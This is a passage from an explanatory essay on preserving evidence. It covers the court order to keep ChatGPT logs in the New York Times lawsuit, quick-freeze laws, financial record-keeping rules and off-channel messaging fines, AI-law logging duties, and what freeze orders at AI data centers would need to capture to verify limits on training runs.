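OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats were few compared with the billions it kept, and that nobody had shown they were different. Wang answered with a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user who has found a way to get paywalled Times articles out of ChatGPT hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their chats. If such users delete more often than others, the surviving chats will make copying look rarer than it was. On June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld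 the order and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that used OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored the conversations of businesses with that agreement. This last exemption shows a limit on any preservation duty, which cannot preserve records that were never made.

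The privacy objections were serious because the people whose chats OpenAI now had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and many had deleted those chats because they were private. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the order required it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Law360's *OpenAI* reports that the president of one company that used ChatGPT tried to join the case to oppose the order. OpenAI stored the retained data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. That reduced the chance of misuse, but OpenAI still held chats that users had tried to delete.

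The duty to keep newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) sets out the terms both sides accepted. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to about ninety web domains that the news organizations had named, most of them small news sites. This duty was much narrower than the one in the original order and might have been a reasonable place to start.

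### Which 20 million conversations?

Keeping the chats did not give the news organizations any right to read them, so they had to seek a sample of the retained conversations. They asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, with users' identities removed. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. The news organizations called OpenAI's privacy concerns a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). On January 5, 2026, Stein ruled that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

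OpenAI had delivered the sample in December, after using an AI tool to black out text in 19 billion places. Wang told the company at a hearing in January that the result was "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She put off deciding whether to punish the company.

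In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed billions of consumer conversations and nearly all of its API logs since the lawsuit began, and had made tens of billions more conversations unsearchable by compressing them. They said the deletions continued after Wang's order and removed about 5 percent of the conversations chosen for the sample, which OpenAI replaced with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

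The motion also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court about whether it could search its logs. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee swore that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The news organizations say they later learned of a set of 78 million conversations, already stripped of identities, that OpenAI had been able to search all along.

These are one side's allegations, and the public copy of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. At least one looks overstated. The motion says OpenAI took "no steps" to comply with the preservation order, but the agreement that ended the order refers to separate data tables OpenAI had created because of it. However, Wang said at a February 2026 hearing that there was an "ongoing issue" over how and whether OpenAI had complied.

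OpenAI replied in August that the news organizations were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's extensive internal use of OpenAI's models.

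The dispute over the sample became more important in October, when OpenAI used the sample in its defense. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. If the deleted 5 percent were typical of the rest, restoring them would change the count by only about one. But if users who copied articles were especially likely to delete their chats, the missing conversations could have contained many more cases. The sample cannot show which is true because it does not include the deleted chats.

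The news organizations want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their work. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide parts of the case without a trial.

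### Freeze now, read later

Wang's order required OpenAI to keep chats that nobody outside the company could yet read. Criminal investigators have long separated preserving data from reading it, on a smaller scale. In a "quick freeze", an official tells a phone company, e-mail provider or other service to preserve particular data at once, then applies for permission to see it. The provider may otherwise delete the data during the days or weeks the application takes.

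The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to have such a power. Under Article 16, authorities must be able to secure specified stored data quickly, especially data at risk of being lost or changed. The recipient of an order must keep the data intact for as long as necessary, up to 90 days, though a country may allow renewals. Countries must also be able to require the recipient to keep the order secret. A separate article lets one member ask another to freeze data on the other's territory, and that freeze must last at least 60 days.

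The American version, section 2703(f) of Title 18, is faster still because it doesn't require a judge's approval. When a government agency sends a request, the provider must preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and the agency can extend this by another 90. Providers commonly copy the account, so if the suspect deletes an e-mail the next morning, it survives in a copy the suspect may not know about.

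Critics, including the law professor Orin Kerr, argue that copying someone's private messages is a seizure under the US Constitution even before anyone reads them, so the government should need a good reason first. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California rejected that argument in the Rosenow case, reasoning that the defendant could still use his account. Critics still worry that an agency can have many accounts copied on a hunch and decide later which ones to pursue.

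Since August 18, 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one participating EU country has been able to send a European Preservation Order directly to a service provider's representative in another, wherever the provider stores the data. The provider must preserve the data without undue delay. The duty lapses after 60 days unless the authority confirms that it has formally requested the data. The authority can extend this period by 30 days if it needs more time to make the request. A provider that disobeys can face a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. These orders have been available for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

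A quick freeze order generally goes to a company that is not the suspect, so the company gains little from destroying the data and can copy it before the suspect hears anything. Challenge inspections usually lack this advantage. If an AI developer rents its chips from a cloud company, the cloud company could similarly hold some of the developer's logs. But a government that runs its own secret data center would be both the suspect and the recipient of the order.

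## What do rules that require records at all times add?

A freeze can only protect records that still exist when it begins. The order to keep ChatGPT's output logs, for example, could not save chats that OpenAI had already erased. An order also cannot produce a record of something nobody wrote down. Standing retention rules address both gaps by specifying in advance what a firm must record and how long it must keep it, so the regulator does not have to suspect a problem before the evidence is lost.

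Financial regulators have decades of experience with such rules. Some of it is about firms that broke them without deleting anything.

### What a stockbroker must keep

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets how long broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep records. A companion rule lists records that they must create, including a daily record of every purchase and sale. Under eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, firms must keep the daily trading record for six years, and bank statements, written agreements and business messages for three. These records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm must keep its minute books for as long as the firm exists.

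A firm must keep the terms of a customer's account for six years after the customer closes it, so it may hold those papers for decades. It must keep reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for only 18 months, and it need not store them at all if it can promptly generate them again on request, which it can do only if it still has the underlying data.

A firm that stores its records electronically must also be ready to hand over any of them immediately when examiners ask. This leaves much less time for tampering than the five days a state can take to admit chemical weapons inspectors.

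Requiring a firm to keep a file for six years achieves little if someone can edit it during that time without being noticed. From 1997, brokers that kept electronic records had to use WORM ("write once, read many") storage, which let them save and read files but not change or erase them. To correct a mistake, a firm had to save a new version beside the old one.

In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to WORM. Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, argued in the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* that technology had changed too much for WORM to remain the only choice. Under the alternative, a firm's staff may modify or delete a record if the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change. The trail must show who made the change, if applicable, and hold enough information to re-create the original. Firms had to comply with the amended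 rule from May 3, 2023, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

Neither WORM storage nor an audit trail stops a firm from saving a false record. An administrator who can edit both a record and its audit trail could also hide a later change, unless the trail uses cryptography to expose it.

WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the trail applies to the required daily record of trades but not to each update the firm makes during the day. A rule for data centers that required only a daily summary of computing jobs would have the same limit. The operator could leave a job out when it first wrote the summary, even though it could not secretly change the summary later.

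The American rule requires an outside company that holds a broker's records, such as a cloud provider, to promise the SEC in writing that it will provide access to them. This would be particularly useful in an inspection because the regulator could ask someone other than the suspect for the records. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, wants the SEC to drop this requirement, as it explains in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*.

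### Phone calls in Europe, audit files after Enron

The European Union's equivalent is MiFID II, a law on investment firms that has applied since January 2018. Firms must record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders or the firm's own trades, even when no trade follows. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. The American rule covers nearly all written communication about the firm's business, but it requires recordings of calls only in limited cases, such as some dealing in swaps.

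MiFID II also requires firms to take reasonable steps to stop employees from conducting this business on private devices that the firm cannot record. Without such a duty, a firm could record every call on its official lines while its traders made deals on their own phones.

The United States extended permanent record-keeping rules to auditors after Arthur Andersen's staff shredded their Enron papers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it a crime for auditors of public companies to knowingly and willfully discard their working papers within five years, and the SEC set a longer period of seven years. The SEC's rule requires firms to keep documents that contradict the auditor's final conclusions as well as those that support them. If this rule had existed in October 2001, shredding the Enron papers would have been illegal regardless of when Andersen learned of the investigation.

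Advance notice can still help a firm that has to keep everything. Senior staff at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US audit regulator planned to inspect. They then had colleagues review and revise the working papers for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its reports. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating on training exams.

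Auditors had a legitimate reason to be working on files at that stage, because the regulator's standard gave them 45 days after an audit report to assemble the final file. The regulator adopted a 14-day limit in 2024. Any retention rule has to set a point when the record becomes final, and a firm that knows what inspectors will look at can use the time before that to alter its files.

### $2.3 billion for unrecorded messages

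The largest test of Rule 17a-4 began in December 2021, when JPMorgan admitted to widespread recordkeeping failures. The SEC then penalized dozens of firms whose staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, personal text messages and other channels that the firms did not record. Lawyers call these "off-channel" communications.

The table shows some of the main rounds, with figures from Finance Magnates, FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M*, and Choe and Patrone's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

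| Date | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | More than $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | More than $390 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | More than $63 million |

These rounds add up to 82 firms, if none appears twice, and about $2 billion. The SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for the whole campaign.

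In the August 2024 cases, the people using unapproved apps included supervisors and senior managers, some of whom would normally have enforced the rules. FX News Group reports that such failures deprive the SEC of messages it needs in its investigations. Preserving every e-mail would not have prevented this. A missing WhatsApp conversation leaves no gap in the archive, so an examiner who reads only the archive cannot tell whether staff also talked elsewhere.

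Most of these bankers probably texted because it was quick and their clients did it, not because they were hiding anything. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from a September 2024 settlement with Qatalyst, arguing that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". They pointed out that Qatalyst had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Choe and Patrone, lawyers at Milbank, also report the complaint that the SEC's approach effectively turned every hallway conversation into a record.

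But people who do have something to hide can use the same opening. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, the SEC alleges that brokers texted investors about an oil and gas offering, later revealed to be a fraud, to conceal what they were doing. They knew that their firm banned texting. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the recordkeeping charge proceed, inferring that the brokers had also known that the firm would not keep the messages. The judge rejected the argument that the duty to keep communications about a broker's "business as such" was too vague to enforce. The judge noted that the SEC's own critics thought the rules needed modernizing, but said that the rules apply as written for now.

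By then the SEC had largely stopped pursuing such cases. Choe and Patrone write that it has brought no similar actions since the administration changed in January 2025. However, Corporate Compliance Insights reports a $500,000 SEC penalty against the broker Velox Clearing in June 2025. In April 2026 the SEC said the earlier campaign had misinterpreted the law and identified no direct harm to investors. In November the SEC (2026) listed fraud, market manipulation and insider trading among its priorities for the past year.

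In April 2025, however, the SEC's commissioners voted two to one against softening the settlement terms that several penalized firms had accepted, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. One of the firms, Apex, challenged that decision and lost in August 2026. According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Finds SEC's Denial Of Settlement Modification Not Arbitrary* (2026), the court accepted that Apex's settlement was stricter than later ones but did not think this was enough to overturn the SEC's decision.

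The rule may also become narrower. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned an October proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. The SEC appears not to have issued one by early December.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has continued to impose fines. It fined Velox $1.3 million after a routine examination found that the chief executive and senior staff regularly did client business on WeChat. The firm had failed to keep more than 10,000 messages, even though its compliance staff had raised the problem. In October 2025, FINRA fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker who had used unapproved messaging and then deleted the evidence.

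The 95 actions show that the practice was common, but not how much of it the SEC missed. An investigator can find an unrecorded conversation only by looking outside the archive, for instance on an employee's phone, as EU inspectors did at IFF, or in the other party's files. At a data center, the equivalent of a banker's private phone would be a second cluster that keeps no logs, or a cluster that the developer rents abroad under another name.

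### What AI laws require companies to keep

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules of the AI laws considered here. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

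The company that provides the system and the organization that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. Article 12 does not require write-once (WORM) storage or an audit trail.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

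Article 73 of the Act comes closest to a freeze. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has to report it and investigate. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases. During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities.

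This rule is sensible because engineers who find a fault want to fix it, and the fix may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But it is a weak freeze, because the provider only has to tell the authorities before altering the system and does not need their permission. It could send a message and start changing the system a minute later. The wording also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a routine update that overwrote the faulty version might fall outside it.

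Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and its original start date was August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the provisions that define them, so it seems likely to have little practical effect before December 2027.

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2025, their providers have had to keep documentation that includes how they trained the model, how long training took and how much computation it used. The EU's AI Office can ask to see it. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is more specific about how long to keep records. Signatories keep the model documentation for ten years after releasing the model, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

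California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. It mainly requires them to disclose information. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law's record-keeping duty is narrow and does not cover training logs. A developer that redacts trade secrets or other sensitive passages from a document it is required to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years.

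The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep details of their safety tests, thorough enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The final text, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, appears to have dropped this duty.

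### Would these records reveal a hidden training run?

In the earlier invented example, a data center's software had already deleted some of the logs of a suspected 21-day training run when another state requested an inspection. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not help an inspector learn about that run, even though six months is long enough to cover it. The minimum applies to logs of what a finished high-risk system did when somebody used it, such as which applicants a hiring tool rejected, and those logs do not record which jobs ran on which chips.

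The documentation for general-purpose models is more useful, because it includes the computation used in training. An inspector could add up the figures for a developer's declared models and compare the total with what its chips could have done in a year. That might expose a very large secret program, but probably not this run, because 21 days is about 6 percent of a year and a developer could easily attribute a gap of that size to idle chips, failed experiments or customers' queries. The documentation is also required only for models that a company has put on the market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, along with systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret government project.

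An inspector could learn a good deal from safety frameworks, test results and incident reports about models the developer admits to having. These records could also contradict a false story, for instance if an old test report mentioned a model missing from the developer's list. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which gives officials some view of unreleased work. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and an employee may be the only source of information about a cluster without logs.

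A complete list of the jobs run on every large cluster would help most. The operator would have to keep it for longer than a rival government takes to become suspicious. None of these AI laws requires such a list. Until a law does, an inspector might learn more from electricity bills and chip invoices, which companies generally have to keep for several years for tax purposes. The power company and the chip seller would also have copies.

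## What would a freeze have to capture at an AI data center?

What a freeze would have to capture depends on what the inspectors suspect. No AI law discussed so far requires a data center to keep a complete list of its jobs, so inspectors would have to work with whatever the site still held when the freeze began. Some evidence would last for years, but some would disappear as soon as a job ended.

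### What would settle a suspicion?

One reason to request an inspection is a suspicion that a training run exceeded an agreed limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computational operations. By their figures, 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators would take about two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, so a forbidden run could easily finish before anyone requested an inspection.

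The best evidence of such a run would be a series of its checkpoints, along with the code and data used to get from each one to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes how inspectors could test this evidence. They choose two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. They could then estimate the total number of operations in the run from the number in that stretch.

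This would check the run that the operator admits to, but would not rule out others. To do that, inspectors would have to account for all of the site's computing time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting". The operator lists what its chips did, the inspectors check the list, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

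Inspectors might instead suspect that a job was not what the operator declared, for example that chips supposedly answering customers' questions were training a new model. They would then need the declared model, a sample of its inputs and outputs, and the settings for running it again. These settings include the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. It takes up only a few bytes, but without it even an honest operator might be unable to reproduce its own results. A failed re-run could therefore mean a false declaration or just a technical fault, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

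If inspectors suspect that the site has more chips than the operator admits, job logs would help little, because nobody would declare the jobs run on secret chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register, and look for rooms missing from the building plans. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, except in emergencies. Removing chips after an inspection request would therefore usually be a breach even without a freeze.

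A freeze order would need to name all these items. An order that protected only "critical data" might miss the most important ones, because existing security standards were not written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists gaps in those standards, including their failure to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.

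Inspectors also can't yet do much of this checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. A freeze might still be worthwhile before then, because inspectors could analyze the preserved records later with better tools.

### From memory to hardware

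The table shows roughly how long each kind of evidence lasts, first under normal operation and then if the operator tries to destroy it. Actual times depend heavily on a site's settings.

| Evidence | Normal operation | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and host memory | Until the job ends | Seconds |
| Running jobs | Until they finish | Seconds |
| Encryption keys | From one connection to years | Seconds |
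| Scheduler records | Minutes to years | Minutes |
| Network telemetry | Days to months | Minutes |
| Checkpoints | Hours to years | Minutes |
| Code and data | Usually years | Minutes per copy |
| Access records | Months or longer | Minutes |
| Video | Weeks to months | Minutes |
| Power records | Often years | Minutes for the operator's copy |
| Hardware | Years | Hours for two servers, weeks for a large hall |

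An honest operator can prevent most of the losses in the middle column by switching off automatic deletion. The losses in the right-hand column are harder to deal with, because nearly everything except the hardware can be lost within minutes. Inspectors would then depend on copies that the operator does not control.

**Memory and running jobs.** A large model does not fit in one AI chip's memory, so the training software splits its weights across many chips. Each chip's memory holds a piece of the model, which inspectors could compare with the declared model. The servers' ordinary memory, called host memory, holds the running code and the data queued for the chips.

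All of this is lost when another job overwrites it, or usually within seconds if the power fails, so an operator who doesn't want to prove the data is gone can just turn the machines off. A wipe that inspectors can verify takes longer. Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a whole pod, a group of linked servers, with random data would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours.

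A running job also shows which machines are working together. An operator can end the job with one command and later restart it from the last checkpoint, so a cheater would lose little by stopping a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. Inspectors also can't use the machines' memory to learn about a run that ended last month.

**Encryption keys.** If a site encrypts its disks, deleting a 32-byte key can make petabytes of files unreadable. A rule against deleting files might not cover this, because the files would still be there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that recordings of network traffic between chips are useful only if the data is unencrypted or someone shares the key. Modern software often makes a new key for each connection and discards it afterwards, so a freeze may come too late to save the key.

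Some newer chips also encrypt their memory while they work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that this feature, confidential computing, can show outsiders what code is running inside the protected area. If the chip is secure, that could give inspectors better evidence than a snapshot they cannot decrypt. The RAND paper expresses doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related features.

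**Scheduler records.** The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines. Its logs are the closest thing most sites have to the complete list of jobs that inspectors would want. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, by default clears a finished job from its active list after five minutes, and it keeps a permanent database of past jobs only if the site sets one up. Kubernetes, another common system, by default deletes its event records after an hour. At a site that relied on these defaults, a freeze with a one-hour deadline could lose the records of jobs that ended just before notice, even if everyone obeyed it.

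**Network telemetry.** Counters that record how much data passed between machines take up little space, and operators may keep them for months. A full recording of the traffic is much larger. Recording one link carrying 100 gigabits per second would produce about a petabyte a day. Cankaya recounts that the US government required its civilian agencies to keep full recordings for 72 hours at its highest logging level, until it rescinded the rule in May 2026. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors may have to wait 120 hours to enter an undeclared site. By then, a recorder that kept only 72 hours of traffic would have overwritten everything from before notice, unless someone had stopped the overwriting.

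**Checkpoints** survive a power cut, but operators routinely delete old ones to save space. If only the final model remains, inspectors have no consecutive pair to test. Even a full series could mislead them, because an operator could join parts of different runs and present them as one. Testing random segments would probably miss the few places where the parts meet, so the RAND paper recommends checks that take less computation and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

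Researchers are trying to reduce the amount of evidence that such tests need. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights. It needs only sparse saved evidence and tolerates small numerical differences between types of chip. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses quick fingerprints of the training state at every step, and is meant to show either that a run used particular data or that it did not. A freeze could preserve such fingerprints, but it could not create them for a run that had finished without them.

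**Code and data.** Code is hard to destroy completely because engineers often have copies on several machines, but it is easy to alter, and inspectors would need the exact version that ran. The RAND paper describes a possible trick in which the supposed training code only copies finished weights hidden in the data. The freeze would also have to capture the order of the data, because a cheat could choose an order that makes a false history look plausible.

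**Access records and video.** Badge records and camera footage can show who entered a hall and whether anyone took equipment out. They could also help inspectors decide whom to interview, which would be useful at a large developer. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, credited 287 contributors, by the RAND paper's count. Video recorders normally overwrite their oldest footage. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to keep footage of sensitive areas for at least three months, which would be long enough for most inspections, but not all AI data centers follow it.

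**Power records.** The operator cannot delete the power company's copy of these records, but a site's total consumption doesn't show what the chips computed. Chip utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and the RAND paper finds no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation even from detailed power measurements. Power records could still expose a crude lie, such as a log showing idle chips in a week when the hall drew nearly full power.

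**Hardware.** Large clusters of chips are easier to find than small ones, and they last longer as evidence because they take much longer to remove. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data center with around 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

### How much can leave in an hour?

The missile treaties gave a base one hour to stop moving launchers. At a data center, an hour is a long time.

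The trillion weights in the earlier example, also called parameters, take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A full checkpoint commonly takes up 14 terabytes, because it stores 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for two running averages that guide the next training step.

| Outbound speed | Weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
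| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |

A 100-gigabit link could carry three such checkpoints in one hour. A one-hour deadline would prevent the weights from leaving only if the site's total outbound speed were below about 4.4 gigabits per second. For the full checkpoint, the limit would be about 31 gigabits per second. Real transfers are somewhat slower than a link's rated speed, but a large site may have several links, and an operator could halve the time needed to send the weights by shrinking them to one byte each.

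A permanent limit on the site's outbound data rate would be more useful than an order to stop within an hour. If the site could never send more than about 185 megabits per second, the 2 terabytes would take a full day to transfer. The limit would have to be in place before notice, and it would not stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

Sending a copy of a model elsewhere lets the operator destroy evidence by deleting the original, without losing a model that may have been very expensive to train. The network company at the other end of the link might notice the burst of traffic but would not normally know what was in it.

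### Stop, copy or lock?

A freeze could stop all work, take a snapshot and let work continue, or leave the machines running but block deletion and outbound transfers.

Stopping everything is the surest way to prevent a forbidden run from finishing. If 10,000 H100s kept training during a 24-hour wait for inspectors, they could complete about 86 percent of a run at the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Their draft would require operators to power off chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor, and the RAND paper lists a temporary shutdown among its emergency measures. These proposals are meant to stop dangerous work, and a shutdown preserves evidence poorly because turning off a machine erases its memory. Pausing the jobs with the power on would keep the memory, but it would not stop an administrator from deleting files or records of past jobs.

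A complete stop would also cut off everyone using models at that site, which might include hospitals and software companies, although some services could move to other data centers. The operator could pause only its training jobs, but inspectors would have to trust it to say which jobs those were, and that may be what the two sides disagree about. A complete stop would create few new user records, but the memory of the paused machines could still contain people's unfinished conversations. Idle chips are also expensive, so governments would probably resist a long stop.

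With a snapshot, the operator copies the memory, the list of running jobs and the recent logs, then carries on. Services might pause only briefly. But *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, points out that all the chips in a training run may have to wait while one saves its memory, because they work in step. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 10,000 H100s hold 800 terabytes, so copying the memory of a random sample of chips would be more practical than copying all of it.

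The bigger difficulty is that an inspection notice warns the operator before the snapshot is taken. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that snapshots must come at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one. Similarly, an operator given an hour to take a snapshot after notice can spend most of that hour loading a harmless model. Equipment that starts copying the moment notice arrives would be better, and random snapshots from the previous weeks would be better still. A single snapshot also provides little evidence about earlier runs and none about later ones.

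Snapshots can contain users' questions and confidential details of the model. The operator could keep an encrypted copy on site and give inspectors only a hash, a short fingerprint they could use to detect any later change to the copy. This would keep the contents from the inspectors for the time being, but the operator would be storing private data that it might otherwise have erased within minutes.

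Blocking deletion and outbound transfers would preserve the most evidence about past runs, including old checkpoints, job records and code. It would not preserve memory, which a working computer constantly overwrites. It would require spare storage, because a run that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour would add 336 terabytes a day.

Live services could continue during a freeze. Their answers have to leave the building, so the freeze could limit outgoing traffic but not block all of it. Text needs little bandwidth. A service that produced a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at four bytes each, would send 32 megabits per second, and at that speed 2 terabytes of model weights would take nearly six days to leave. But Cankaya's cost estimate for monitoring equipment allows for total traffic up to 100 times what customers' requests and answers would need, and a limit set that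 high would let the weights out in about 83 minutes. A traffic limit would probably work well for a site that serves only text, and badly for one that sends video or large files.

This design would also keep conversations that users had tried to delete, as the court order against OpenAI did. To limit the harm, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the operator could keep the data for only a few days if inspectors find no discrepancy, or that large customers could store their own. It also suggests that inspectors could choose a random sample by its hashes, without seeing the contents, and the operator would keep only that sample. The paper estimates that storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a model, so privacy is a much stronger objection than cost.

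For most suspicions, blocking deletion and large transfers looks like the best first step, since it takes effect quickly and leaves services running. Random snapshots could then capture the contents of memory, and inspectors could ask for particular jobs to be paused if they looked like a forbidden run. None of these measures would reliably stop an administrator who controls the whole site and is willing to be caught.

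### What if the run moves to another building?

Unlike a missile launcher, a training run can have copies in several places. Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint every hour and automatically copies it to a second data center. When notice arrives, the operator can obey the freeze at the first site and restart the run at the second, losing at most about an hour's work. A ban on outbound transfers would not prevent this, because the latest copy would already be at the second site.

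The run may also have been spread across several buildings from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split training across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption deliberately pessimistic, but it is sensible for a government trying to catch a determined cheat. If four sites shared a run equally, each site's records would show only a quarter of the operations, and the run might appear to be below the limit.

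Splitting a training run across data centers also complicates the use of monitoring equipment. Cankaya's design records the data entering and leaving a closed group of machines. In the online discussion of the draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a commenter asks whether the design would require banning training across data centers, and the reply calls this "a tricky edge case".

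A freeze could instead apply to the run, covering every site that worked on it or held its checkpoints. Inspectors might be able to locate the other sites from network counters and scheduler records at the first building. Extra copies of the checkpoints could even help inspectors, since an operator would have to delete all of them to destroy the evidence. But if a copy was in a building the request didn't cover, inspectors might need a second request to reach it, and the operator would have had the time between the two requests to remove the evidence there.

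## Can logs be built so that deletion shows?

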